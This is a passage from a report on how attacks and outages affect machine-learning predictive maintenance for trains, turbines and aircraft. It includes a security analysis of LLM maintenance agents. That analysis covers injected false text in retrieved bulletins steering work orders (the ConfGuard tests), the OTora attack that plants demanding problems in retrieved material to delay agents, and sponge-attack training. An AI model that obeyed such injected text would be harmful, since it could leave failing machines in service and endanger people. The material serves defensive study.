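Deutsche Windtechnik, a firm that maintains wind turbines, had a much shorter outage. Attackers targeted its IT systems on the night of 11–12 April 2022, and the company switched off its remote monitoring connections to the turbines as a precaution. It restored them after one to two days and resumed maintenance work on 14 April with minor restrictions. It reported no damage to turbines and did not mention machine learning. In the gearbox example, an outage of this length would cause no missed failures.

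After an attack on 31 March, the turbine manufacturer Nordex had similarly disabled its own remote access to turbines under contract as a precaution, and the turbines kept running (Power Engineering International, *Wind Turbine Major Nordex Hit by Cyber Attack*, 2022). The article does not say that a prediction model was involved.

Trains in Denmark stopped for several hours on Saturday 29 October 2022 after Supeo, a software supplier, shut down its servers. Criminals had broken into a Supeo software testing environment, Euronews (2022) reported. Supeo sells asset-management software to railways, but the trains stopped because drivers lost access to a mobile app that gives them speed limits and details of track work, according to SecurityWeek. The incident was not a maintenance outage or a machine-learning failure.

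Deutsche Windtechnik, Nordex and Supeo all switched off systems themselves. An attacker may therefore interrupt a maintenance service without reaching the part that makes predictions, and the outage lasts until the company is confident it can reconnect safely.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes how they destroyed controllers in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Local grid companies lost contact with the farms, although generation continued. The attackers also reset the firewalls that gave service staff remote access, which erased evidence of what they had done. A maintenance model that relied on the damaged communication and control equipment would have lost its data too.

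In the clearest recent case of a supplier's outage, Alpena Township, Michigan, which has about 9,100 residents, lost remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems on 27 July 2026. The township monitors its wells, pumps, tanks and sewer stations through a cloud platform run by UIS. According to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026), the township's operator said hackers had attacked the platform. The operator had to reprogram controllers at several sites to restore the connections. Monitoring was back by 28 August, and water and sewer service continued throughout. Other UIS customers fared worse because their monitoring networks also controlled water treatment. The article does not mention machine learning.

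The Alpena attack was part of a wider campaign. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warns that similar network setups, installed by the same outside companies, may let attackers repeat a successful attack at many utilities. A shared maintenance platform creates the same risk.

### When old predictions look current

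In all these cases, the companies knew they had lost a connection. An outage that nobody notices is more dangerous. Suppose the link to an aircraft engine fails when the engine's predicted remaining life is 45 cycles, and the dashboard continues to show 45. The airline orders a part when the prediction reaches 30, so it should order after another 15 flights, but the displayed number never falls that far. This has the same effect as a failure-masking attack, even though nobody has altered a reading.

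One safeguard is a heartbeat, a short message that a device sends at fixed intervals even when it has nothing to report. If several in a row fail to arrive, the system alerts staff. A heartbeat shows that the device and its link are working, but the attached sensor or the prediction software may still have stopped working.

A data-age check covers more of the pipeline. If the measurement behind a prediction is older than a set limit, the dashboard replaces the prediction with "no current forecast". On the Porto trains, which send data every five minutes, a limit of 15 minutes would allow for a couple of missed transmissions, and staff would still learn of a longer interruption soon after it began.

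A check for stale data has to use the time the sensor took the reading. A server may stamp an old reading with the time it arrived, or preprocessing software may fill a gap by repeating the last known value. The model then produces a new prediction from old data. The software should therefore attach the age of the oldest essential reading to each prediction.

A sensor stuck at one value can still send correct timestamps, so operators also need to check for signals that have stopped varying. An attacker who can change both readings and timestamps can defeat all these checks by replaying old data as new. Signed timestamps and message counters make this replay harder, unless the attacker controls the device that signs them.

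Staff who know that a prediction is old can still use it. If the last prediction before the link failed was 45 cycles and the engine has flown 15 since, the estimate is now 30, and the airline can order the part. This does not help with a fault that begins after the link fails, and it is of little use for healthy engines whose predictions are capped at 125 cycles.

### Inputs that slow the model down

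An attacker may be able to make a model take much longer to answer without changing the answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks on systems such as self-driving cars and language models. The attacker exploits a step whose workload depends on the input, for example by making an object detector process thousands of nonexistent objects. One ordinary-looking request can then use far more computing time than usual, so limiting the number of requests may not stop the attack.

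Many maintenance models are harder to slow down this way. A neural network that always reads 80 cycles from 14 sensors normally performs about the same number of calculations whatever the readings are. A warning that comes 30 days ahead also leaves plenty of time to absorb a delay.

Delays can still accumulate when many machines share a server, which Gu and colleagues identify as one way a slow model causes a system failure. Suppose a server handles 100 trains, each train sends data every five minutes, and each prediction takes one second. The server is busy for 100 of every 300 seconds. If an attack makes each prediction take four seconds, the server receives 400 seconds of work every five minutes, and the queue grows by 100 seconds. After six hours, new readings wait two hours for a prediction, which is as much notice as the Porto metro needs to withdraw a train. The operator can prevent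 this by limiting the time spent on each request and processing only the newest window of data from each train. An attacker could also create a backlog for the human planners who review doubtful predictions.

Attackers can build in slowness during training. Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, tested this on models that recognise human activity from phone motion sensors. They replaced the usual training loss $L$ with

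$$L_{\text{sponge}} = L - \lambda E,$$

where $E$ approximates the number of non-zero values inside the network and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. Training makes $L_{\text{sponge}}$ as small as possible, so the network learns to keep more of its internal values above or below zero. Hardware that saves time and energy by skipping zeros can then skip fewer of them.

Energy use and response time rose as Gu and colleagues applied the attack to more of the training data. They tested it on a desktop computer, and some measurements were close to zero, probably because the measuring tool was too coarse. The results are therefore weak evidence about a battery-powered vibration sensor, for which the main danger would be a flat battery. The researchers also note that ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip zeros automatically. Removing 10% of the network's neurons after training greatly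 reduced energy use and response time while keeping accuracy similar.

Language-model agents that turn alerts into work orders may be easier to delay, because the length of their reasoning depends on what they read. *OTora* (2026) describes an attack that plants demanding problems in the material an agent retrieves. Working on these problems makes the agent exceed its time limit, though it then completes its original task correctly. The attack was not aimed at maintenance agents. An operator can limit the risk by sending an alert straight to a planner if the agent has not handled it within a few minutes.

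### Restoring the service

To restart predictions, staff need the model file, the preprocessing software, the scale for each sensor, the alert thresholds and recent readings. A model restored with the wrong temperature scale can run normally but give wrong predictions for every machine.

Gaps in the readings can extend the outage. A model that needs readings from 80 consecutive cycles cannot make a normal prediction after a gap until it has readings from 80 new ones. This takes 20 days for an aircraft that makes four flights a day. If the aircraft stored its readings during the outage, the operator can load them in order and avoid the wait.

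Backups may be unavailable when the operator needs them. In October 2026, the software supplier ConnectWise suspended its cloud backup service after attackers used the company's application identities to break into customers' Microsoft 365 accounts (Zorz, 2026, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access*). An operator can avoid depending on a supplier for backups by keeping an offline copy outside the supplier's control.

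The next task is to check that nobody altered the files. Staff can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file changes. They can record the hash offline when they approve a model and compare it with the hash of the restored copy. A match shows that the file is the one they approved, but a model poisoned before approval would also match.

Choosing a safe backup can be difficult because intruders may have been in the system for months. The attackers in Poland also targeted a large heat and power plant, where security software blocked their data-wiping program. CERT Polska found that suspicious activity there began between March and May 2025, at least seven months before the attack, though it could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible. A backup from the week before the attack would have offered little assurance of being clean.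 Checking version numbers is not enough either, because the corrupted software that the attackers loaded onto some of the wind and solar farms' controllers had an ordinary-looking version number.

The FBI and EPA advise utilities to check backups of controller programs for malicious changes before restoring them. After restoring a maintenance model, staff could run it on test cases stored offline and compare its predictions with those recorded when the model was approved. Before retraining the model on recent repair records, they should also check those records against paper job sheets or parts invoices.

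Restarting the model releases the alerts that would have come during the outage. Suppose alerts normally lead to ten inspections a week and the crews can do 14. If they do none during a six-week outage, they will have a backlog of 60 inspections, which will take 15 weeks to clear at four extra a week. That is far longer than the 30-day warning, so they would have to start with the machines closest to failure or bring in more people. After a two-day outage, the backlog is about three inspections, and the crews can clear it within a week.

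### Local copies and a rehearsed fallback schedule

A copy of the model on a computer at the wind farm or on the train can keep making predictions when the link, the central server or the vendor's cloud fails. The operator needs the vendor's permission to keep one, and has to update and protect it like the original. While offline, the copy cannot compare a machine with the rest of the fleet.

At an unstaffed site, the local alert still has to reach someone elsewhere. Enercon found that many wind farms had no backup link and began preparing mobile-network equipment for them. But the Polish substations typically had both a primary and a backup link. The Polish farms lost contact because the attackers destroyed the controllers, so a backup link alone would not have kept them connected. The attackers could also have destroyed a local model on a computer in the same network.

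A private mobile network keeps out the public internet, but its owner still has to restrict what each connected device can reach. In July 2026, the FBI and EPA suggested that utilities consider such networks to isolate their equipment. The following month, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attackers had used one in a December 2025 attack on a second Polish heat and power plant.

If no model is running, the operator needs a fallback schedule that specifies which machines to inspect, how often, and who decides when to start inspecting. In the gearbox example, if a mechanic can detect wear as early as the model does, 30 days before failure, inspecting every 20 days always leaves at least 10 days to act. The first round must be finished by day 20 of the outage, so a two-day outage requires no extra work.

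Even this may be impossible for a large fleet. Inspecting 5,800 turbines every 20 days would mean 290 inspections a day, while Enercon's teams, working around the clock, reconnected only about 100 turbines a day. An operator would have to inspect mainly old machines and those with the lowest predictions before the outage, and accept the added cost and some risk on the others. Mechanics may also notice internal wear later than a vibration sensor would, which would require a shorter interval.

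Rehearsals can show whether a utility has enough staff. The FBI and EPA recommend that operators practise running their equipment manually and routinely test their backups and standby systems. During the July 2026 attacks, water utilities shut down control computers and sent staff out to operate equipment by hand, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*. Staff operating pumps cannot also inspect them, so a realistic rehearsal should assume that the controls and the maintenance predictions fail together.

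## How a wrong prediction becomes a maintenance action

A corrupted prediction causes harm only when someone acts on it or leaves a failing part alone because of it. A rule, a person or a safety device may still stop the error before it affects the machine. The table shows how the usual steps affect the two performance degradation attacks.

| Step | False-alarm attack | Failure-masking attack |
|---|---|---|
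| Alert threshold | Stops it if the prediction stays above the limit | Stops it if the prediction still falls below the limit in time |
| Planner's review | Stops it if other evidence shows a healthy machine | Usually lets it pass, because there is no alert to review |
| Inspection | Stops it if the mechanic can tell that the part is sound | Stops it only if the inspection was due anyway |
| Spare parts and crew | Let it pass, though a shortage may delay the work | Let it pass, because nobody has requested a part |
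| Independent alarm or protective trip | Plays no role | May prevent serious damage, but acts late |

### From the threshold to the workshop

An attack changes the decision only if it moves the prediction across the threshold. If an attack lowers the predicted remaining life by 67 cycles at the airline that orders at 30 cycles, the prediction for a new engine is still 58 cycles, so the airline does not place an order. For an engine with 90 cycles left, the prediction drops to 23 cycles and the airline orders.

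Some operators have more than one level of warning. Under Network Rail's *National Operating Procedure (NOP) 3.22* (2017), condition-monitoring alarms can justify emergency access to the track, while lesser alerts go through normal work planning. An attack that downgraded an alarm to an alert would therefore delay the repair without hiding the fault.

The planner's review is the first step that involves judgement. Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples (2020), in *Modelling decision-making within rail maintenance control rooms*, interviewed six technicians in three British control rooms about 24 difficult faults. They divided the response into four stages: receiving the notification, checking that the fault is genuine, diagnosing it and planning the repair. A false alarm must pass the second stage to lead to a repair, and the technician can catch it there only with other evidence.

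*Alarm handling for health monitoring* (Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes a London control room for railway electricity where operators had four screens with much duplicated information and often used the duplicates to confirm a fault. Agreement between two screens proves little if both show the same falsified reading. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

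An inspection can show whether the prediction is right if the damage is easy to see or measure. A mechanic can test a train's compressor for an air leak in place, but may have to dismantle a gearbox to examine its bearings, and by then the operator has paid for much of the replacement job. Inspections can also be dangerous. Staff who inspect a healthy turnout because of a false alarm still face the risks of working beside the track.

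Once a planner has approved the job, the remaining steps rarely expose a false alarm in time. The storekeeper checks whether the part is in stock and the scheduler checks whether a crew is free, but neither normally checks whether the old part has worn out. A sudden rise in orders across the fleet or workshop reports that the removed parts were sound could reveal the attack, but the operator would already have spent money.

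Protective devices respond to a dangerous condition in the machine, whatever the maintenance model predicts. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a mechanical pressure-release valve, which a cyberattack cannot disable because it has no connection to the network. Networked safety systems are more exposed. In a 2017 attack on a Saudi oil and gas plant, an error in the intruders' software caused such a system to shut down the plant, which prevented physical damage.

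A trip that stops an overheating pump may save the pump, but it still causes an unplanned outage. The trip also needs its own sensor, because if it uses the same falsified temperature as the prediction model, one attack can defeat both. Some machines, such as a helicopter's tail rotor in flight, cannot safely stop at once.

### Why a masked failure meets fewer checks

A false alarm usually sends someone to check the component. A masked failure produces no alert, so it can be caught only in other ways, such as by a routine inspection, a driver who hears an odd noise, or a protective trip.

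A routine inspection can catch serious damage, and it takes place whatever a prediction model shows. In June 2022, a maintenance team at Norwich Airport was doing a daily walkaround of a helicopter when they noticed a hole worn in the cover over a tail rotor bearing. They removed the cover and found the bearing badly damaged, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) in *Leonardo AW139, G-CIMU* (2026). The AAIB concluded that further flights would probably have led to a loss of tail rotor control. But the wear had already gone through the cover, so a walkaround is a last chance to catch such damage and can't replace an early warning.

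Even a correct warning can fail to affect a maintenance decision. The AAIB's file on another helicopter, *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, describes an accident in the North Sea in December 2016. The day before the accident, the monitoring system recorded excessive vibration from a tail rotor bearing. An engineer downloaded the data that night and noticed an anomaly, but missed the readings above the limit, partly because of how the software displayed them, and the helicopter returned to service.

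On the helicopter's first flight the next day, the system recorded more high readings, but nobody was due to download them until the helicopter was back in Aberdeen. At the next take-off it swung 45 degrees to the right without a command, which the crew attributed to wind. As it landed on an offshore platform, the crew lost all control of its heading. Nobody was hurt.

Neither case involved an attacker. The North Sea accident happened despite accurate data and a trained reviewer, and a failure-masking attack would have removed even the anomaly that the engineer noticed. The AAIB recommended that crews receive such warnings before take-off and after landing. Europe's aviation regulator declined to require this, calling it unjustified and potentially counterproductive. The AAIB rated that response "Not Adequate".

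Operators can easily plan for false alarms and forget about missed failures. CISA's guidance includes a fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the assessment lists for a wrong prediction is premature replacement, although the guidance warns elsewhere that staff who rely on AI may miss whatever the AI misses. Predictive maintenance saves money partly by reducing routine inspections, which are the main way to catch a masked failure.

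### When staff stop believing the alarms

Repeated false alarms can weaken the planner's review until it no longer protects against real failures. Cary and Cebul warn that attackers could use false alarms to desensitise operators, who would probably start ignoring the alerts or make the detector less sensitive. They cite the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where many simultaneous alarms made it harder for operators to understand what was happening.

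Cary and Cebul's warning is about software that detects intruders in industrial networks. Researchers had shown that they could trigger false alarms in such software, but Cary and Cebul only predicted how people would react. A maintenance model's alerts come more slowly, so a gradual loss of trust is a closer comparison than the rush of alarms at Three Mile Island.

Reliabilityweb's *Why More Sensors Can Lead to Less Trust on the Plant Floor* describes how technicians gradually lose trust in alarms. They check the first few false alarms on a machine properly, stop believing them by about the tenth, and have muted them by the thirtieth. They also begin to doubt alerts about other machines, because the same system produced them. This trade-press account has no measurements behind its numbers, but it matches conditions in the London control room, where operators were usually busy with other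 work when an alarm arrived and had to pick out spurious alarms caused by testing, maintenance or unknown faults.

In the invented example from the first section, the model raised 20 alerts, of which eight were correct, and missed two failures. Suppose an attacker adds 40 false alarms without suppressing any real alerts, so that only 13% of the alerts are correct, and the planners still have time to check only 20. If they cannot tell real alerts from false ones, they will find about three of the eight real ones. The operator then misses about seven failures instead of two.

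Raising the alert threshold would reduce the workload but also remove some true warnings. Helping planners reject false alarms quickly is safer, for example by showing which readings caused each alert and how they compare with a separate sensor. CISA's guidance is that false alarms should be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them. CISA also advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults they expect, which would make a sudden change easier to notice.

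### Trusting a reassuring prediction

People can also trust a model too much. Research on automation separates errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem that the system did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises this work before applying it to language models. In maintenance, replacing a good bearing because the model predicted it would fail is an error of commission, while ignoring a noisy bearing because the dashboard shows 100 cycles left is an error of omission.

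The evidence on how often people accept wrong predictions is mixed, and most of it comes from outside maintenance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Challenging a maintenance prediction can take much more effort, because the planner may have to phone a depot and arrange an inspection.

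Planners, however, know their machines and have to deal with the results. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found overreliance and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers or tasks unrelated to the participants' jobs. The evidence of overreliance was much weaker where experts did realistic work, as they did in all four studies that found none. Experienced planners may therefore be fairly good at rejecting a strange alert. This evidence is less relevant to masked failures, since a planner with hundreds of healthy-looking machines has no particular prediction to question.

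One way to reduce overreliance is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the model's prediction. A mechanic could record a compressor's condition during a routine service, then open the prediction, and someone would investigate if the two differ. This requires mechanics who can still judge a machine without the model, and CISA warns that this skill may fade as staff come to depend on AI.

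### Agents that turn predictions into work orders

*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes a language-model agent from IBM that does part of the planner's job. The case study covers 11 chillers, the machines that cool water for large buildings. An engineer asks a question in ordinary language, such as what maintenance a chiller will need next month. The agent writes a short program, runs it on the maintenance data, examines the result and repeats these steps until it has an answer.

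The data include alerts, unusual readings and several years of work orders. Many of the old orders had no failure category, so Zhou and Patel used language models to sort them into 137 failure and maintenance codes. The system recommends new work by matching each alert to a type of failure and ranking the jobs by how frequent and severe the alerts are. Repeated false alerts could therefore move a healthy chiller up the list, and a false entry in the old records could affect the forecast.

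Much of this work is still experimental. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulated plant and more than 140 test questions, and developers have submitted over 500 agents to it. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) describes how the benchmark divides the work among four specialised agents, which handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasts and work orders. Arunkumar and colleagues write that maintenance agents are already common in production, but give no figures.

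An agent can read far more alerts than a planner, and it doesn't tire. But it also reads manuals and service bulletins, which gives an attacker a new way to change its decisions by putting false text in one of them. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. An agent that postpones work on a train's brakes is making a safety decision, even if the software labels the task as scheduling.

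### Attacks on a maintenance agent

In their ConfGuard study, Arunkumar and colleagues tested both ways of misleading an agent: placing false text in the documents it consults and altering the sensor readings behind the remaining-life prediction. Either can lead to suppressed maintenance, in which the agent leaves a failing machine in service, or to premature replacement of a healthy one. They assume that a missed failure costs $50,000 and needless maintenance $200, so one missed failure costs as much as 250 unnecessary maintenance jobs.

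The two routes need different checks. Suppose the model predicts that an engine has 70 cycles left, with a likely range of 42 to 98, and the agent reads a forged bulletin with an instruction to replace the part immediately. The agent can report the prediction correctly and still order the replacement, so checking the reported number would not detect the attack. ConfGuard instead compares the order with a fixed rule. Under this rule, the correct action is immediate maintenance if the whole range is below 25 cycles, no action if it is all above 60, and an inspection otherwise. A range of 42 to 98 requires an inspection, so the software rejects the replacement order. The agent gets one chance to correct the order before the case goes to a person.

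That rule does not help if the prediction is false, so ConfGuard also checks each prediction against the machine's history. The researchers tested the agent on 300 cases for each attack. With written instructions but neither check, false text produced the order the attacker wanted in 29% of cases, and altered readings led to a harmful order in 54% of the cases where one was possible. With both checks, these figures fell to zero and 12%.

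The software rejects any order whose urgency differs from the rule, so the zero shows that this check worked as designed, not that the language model had learned to resist false text. The 12% does measure what gets through, but the altered readings in this test pushed predictions toward failure, so the figure describes needless maintenance and provides little evidence about suppressed repairs.

Using the fixed rule alone made the agent more vulnerable to altered readings, and the agent issued harmful orders in 88% of cases. Without the rule check, the agent had often responded to a false prediction by ordering an inspection, which did no harm. The check rejected those inspections because they did not match the false prediction. A human planner under strict instructions to follow the model could make the same mistake.

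The agents were also unreliable without any attack. Five language models each received a simple written rule for choosing between maintenance, inspection and no action, and their first answers broke it in 41% to 65% of ordinary cases. They usually chose an inspection when the rule required something else. After one correction, all five followed the rule. The models were small and open, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might follow the rule better or respond differently to false text.

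The checks cover only the urgency of the work. False text could still change a part number, a technician's required qualification or a date. The researchers estimate that each of these mistakes would cost roughly $100 to $2,000. A separate check that tracks which values came from retrieved documents caught these changes and referred the orders to a person.

When the attacker combined false text with altered readings, the average cost per decision was $587 with written instructions alone and $55 with both checks. The finding that both checks lowered the cost is more reliable than the dollar amounts, which depend on assumed prices. The calculation also counts inspections as free, which favors an agent that orders too many. The agent tests used only simulated engines and false documents generated from templates, not real forgeries. The researchers tested the history check on real compressor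 data, but without an agent.

### When every decision goes to a person

Referring doubtful cases to people protects against wrong decisions but also lets an attacker waste those people's time. Arunkumar and colleagues found that altered readings could send 96% of decisions to a human planner. They price each referral at $45, for half an hour of the planner's time, so referrals during an attack cost about $43 per decision and don't improve maintenance. Without an attack, the two checks referred 8% of decisions, at an average cost of $3.60 per decision.

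For an operator that makes 100 such decisions a day, referrals would normally take four hours of planners' time. Under the attack they would take 48 hours, the full working day of six planners. If the operator has only two planners, the queue grows every day, and it may contain a warning of a real failure. The $43 does not include the cost of a failure that happens before a planner reaches its warning. The planners also see almost nothing but false warnings, which is the kind of situation that leads people to mute alarms.

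This attack is at least easy to notice, because an operator that knows its usual referral rate can treat a sudden rise across the fleet as a sign of an attack or a widespread sensor fault. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest combining an alarm for such rises with a limit on referrals per machine, but they tested neither measure.

An operator that sets a limit also needs a rule for the cases above it. Planners could start with the machines whose failure would do the most harm and those that have gone longest without an inspection, using records that the attacker has not been able to change. Letting the agent decide these cases would remove the protection just when the readings are least trustworthy. Sorting the queue by predicted remaining life would be little better, because those predictions are in doubt.

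## What wasted parts, missed failures and outages cost

An attack on the predictions can make the operator pay for needless replacements, breakdowns, and inspections needed when forecasts are missing. The sum of these costs gives a common measure for comparing attacks. It includes only the operator's own spending, not what delays and accidents cost passengers, customers and the public.

### The basic formula

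The simplest version needs two counts and two prices:

$$C = c_r A + c_f M.$$

Here $A$ is the number of alarms the operator acts on, true or false, and $c_r$ is the cost of a planned replacement. $M$ is the number of missed failures, and $c_f$ is the cost of one failure. A failing part needs replacing whether or not the model catches it, so each extra missed failure adds $c_f - c_r$.

If mechanics inspect before they replace, some alarms end with the old part staying in place. With $I$ inspections at a price of $c_i$ and $R$ replacements, the bill becomes

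$$C = c_i I + c_r R + c_f M.$$

Suppose a planned replacement costs €2,000, made up of €1,200 for the part and €800 for labour. After a breakdown, the operator buys the same part, pays €3,800 for an emergency crew and express delivery, and loses €1,500 for each of the 30 hours the machine is down. The failure price is then €50,000, 90% of it from downtime. If no spare is in stock and the machine is down for another 20 hours, the failure price rises to €80,000.

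A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without the period it covers. Florian, Sgarbossa and Zennaro, in *Machine Learning for Predictive Maintenance*, multiply the rate by how often the model runs. For 495 healthy components, a rate of 2% per month produces about ten false alarms a month, but 2% per daily run produces about 300.

The monthly formula already counts the full price of the new part, so it has no separate item for lost remaining life. The loss shows up in the cost per cycle of use. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues, 2023) divides a component's average maintenance cost by its average time in service. Suppose the airline's engine part costs €100,000 to replace and would last 200 cycles. Replacing it with 10 cycles unused costs €526 per cycle. If the earlier false-alarm attack leaves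 77 cycles unused, the cost rises to €813 per cycle.

### What is sunk, and what a returned part can recover

Money is sunk when no later decision can get it back. The €800 of labour for a needless replacement is sunk once the mechanic has done the job, but part of the €1,200 for the component may be recoverable.

Suppose the removed part cost €1,200 and has 60% of its life left. If the workshop scraps it, the operator loses €720. The other €480 is not wasted, because the machine now has a part with its full life ahead. If the workshop tests the old part for €150 and puts it back in stock, the operator recovers a net €570, provided another machine needs the part and safety rules allow its reuse.

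Operators can usually return unfitted new parts to stock, so discovering a false-alarm attack a day earlier can save a lot of money. An operator that discovers the attack halfway through a round of replacements should therefore cancel the rest, even if it has already paid for the parts.

Testing returned parts is less reliable than this arithmetic suggests. Maintenance staff label a unit "no fault found" when it was removed as faulty but passes its test. The unit may be good, or the test may have missed a fault, so *An economic analysis of false alarms and no fault found events* (Ilarslan, Ungar and Ilarslan, 2016) uses the probability of each. The US Defense Department spends about $2 billion a year removing and replacing aircraft units that then pass their tests, according to NCMS's *Taking Aim at Hard-to-Hit, Intermittent Wiring Faults with Improved Test Equipment*. Some of these units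 go back into service with an intermittent fault and fail again. *A research study of no fault found (NFF)* (Hockley and Lacey, 2016) found that the problem also reduces the number of aircraft available in Britain's Royal Air Force. None of this evidence involves an attacker, and much of it concerns electronics, where faults come and go more than in a worn bearing.

### One invented fleet

In this invented example, an operator has 500 identical components, of which five fail each month. The model detects 80% of failures in time and raises false alarms for 2% of the healthy components. Each replacement costs €2,000 and each failure €50,000.

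In a normal month the model catches four failures and misses one. It also raises 9.9 false alarms on average, since 2% of 495 is 9.9. If the operator replaces a part at every alarm, the bill is

$$13.9 \times 2{,}000 + 1 \times 50{,}000 = €77{,}800.$$

A false-alarm attack that raises the rate to 30% produces 148.5 false alarms. The 138.6 extra replacements add €277,200.

If a failure-masking attack cuts detection to 20%, the operator misses four failures instead of one. The three extra missed failures cost €150,000, but the operator saves €6,000 by making three fewer planned replacements, so the attack adds €144,000 in total.

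An availability attack stops the alarms, so the operator inspects all 500 components at €100 each, finds three of the five that are failing and replaces them. The other two break down, and the month costs €156,000, which is €78,200 more than normal. Without the inspections, all five would have broken down at a cost of €250,000, so the inspections save €94,000.

Suppose a mechanic inspects each part that triggers an alarm before replacing it. Each inspection costs €100, and the inspections rule out 90% of the false alarms and none of the true ones.

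| Month | Replace at every alarm | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | €77,800 | €61,370 |
| False alarms rise to 30% | +€277,200 | +€41,580 |
| Detection falls to 20% | +€144,000 | +€143,700 |
| Outage, every part inspected | +€78,200 | +€94,630 |

Inspection reduces the cost of a false alarm from €2,000 to €300, which is €100 for the inspection plus a one-in-ten chance of a needless replacement. This moves the false-alarm attack from the most costly to the least costly. Inspection has almost no effect on the cost of masked failures, because they raise no alarm. The only difference is that the operator saves three €100 inspections.

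The month with the outage still costs €156,000. The extra cost attributed to the outage rises because the normal month used for comparison is now €16,430 cheaper.

The ranking also depends on how strong each attack is. Without inspections, the false-alarm attack costs more than the failure-masking attack only if it raises the false-alarm rate above about 16.5%. With inspections, it would have to flag nearly every healthy component in the fleet to cost more.

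The savings from inspection depend heavily on the assumption that inspectors never clear a failing part. Each such mistake turns a €2,000 replacement into a €50,000 breakdown. If inspectors wrongly cleared more than about 9% of true alarms, inspections would lose money in a normal month, though they would still save a lot during a false-alarm attack.

### Prices in wind power, aviation and electricity supply

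The invented failure costs 25 times as much as a planned replacement. Published ratios differ widely. *Optimal maintenance schedule for a wind turbine with aging components* (2020) uses these base values for one turbine, with the failure costs taken from an earlier paper:

| Component | Replacement after failure | Planned replacement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | $202,000 | $60,000 | 3.4 |
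| Rotor | $162,000 | $45,000 | 3.6 |
| Generator | $150,000 | $40,000 | 3.8 |
| Main bearing | $110,000 | $30,000 | 3.7 |

The planned figures exclude a fixed $10,000 for each maintenance visit. A follow-up, *Optimal preventive maintenance scheduling for wind turbines under condition monitoring* (2021), explains that the failure cost for a gearbox includes logistics and downtime as well as the new unit. In the model, a gearbox loses $400 of value for every month of use, so replacing one two years early wastes $9,600.

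If a failure in the invented fleet costs only 3.4 times as much as a replacement, and a replacement still costs €2,000, then a failure costs about €6,700. The failure-masking attack then adds only about €14,000, and the false-alarm attack is the more expensive of the two even with inspections. Because the ranking depends on this ratio, an operator can't rely on a ranking from another industry or from a study such as ConfGuard, which assumed a much higher ratio.

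Breakdowns are still a large expense for the wind industry. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, puts the cost of unplanned failures and unscheduled maintenance at about $7.5 billion, or half of what onshore wind farms spend on operation and maintenance. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) calculates a long-run cost of €46,500 a year for a single gearbox that the operator replaces only after it fails.

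A cheap part can ground an expensive aircraft. Federal News Network's *Air Force has high hopes AI can boost aircraft readiness* describes a US tanker that waited five days in Spain in 2018 because the base had no spare hydraulic pump. The same thing happened about two dozen times in four years, and the Air Force put the cost of the downtime at $6.6 million, which works out to roughly $275,000 each time.

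The airline association IATA (2025) estimates that slow aircraft production cost airlines more than $11 billion in 2025. This includes $3.1 billion for extra maintenance on ageing aircraft, $2.6 billion for leasing more engines while their own are in the workshop, and $1.4 billion for holding more spare parts.

In electricity supply, the price of a part can change a lot between budgets. A small pad-mounted transformer cost $2,500 in 2019 and later more than $4,500, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection*. The cost of a failure also includes electricity that the operator cannot sell. Fallahi and colleagues note that a generator failure at a hydropower plant can force the operator to release water without producing power, and sometimes to pay a penalty for unmet demand.

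Hourly losses from downtime vary even more. *Risk or Replace* (Moradi, Drent and colleagues, 2026) cites Siemens estimates that range from $36,000 an hour for makers of everyday consumer goods to $2.3 million in the car industry. These estimates are for factories, but their spread is a reason for operators to use their own downtime figures.

Many of the prices in research papers are chosen rather than measured. *Planning or Learning* (2026), which schedules maintenance for several bearings, fixes the cost of a maintenance action at 25 units and varies the failure penalty to represent how much risk the operator will accept. *Low-Data Predictive Maintenance of Railway Station Doors and Elevators* (2026) has separate charges for the work, sending out a crew, disruption and delay, and the delay charge grows while a likely fault goes unserviced. Its coefficients are also engineering judgements.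 Such models can show how the best schedule changes with the prices, but they provide no evidence of what a lift failure costs a railway.

### Why the most accurate model may not be the cheapest

Prices also determine when an alert is worth acting on. If a component has a probability $p$ of failing before the next chance to replace it, waiting has an expected cost of $p\,c_f$. Replacing it is cheaper when

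$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_f}.$$

For the invented fleet, this threshold is 4%. If the operator inspects first, acting on a healthy part costs €300 on average, and the threshold falls to about 0.6%. Low thresholds make sense when failures are expensive, but they make false-alarm attacks easier because the attacker only has to raise a healthy part's estimated risk slightly.

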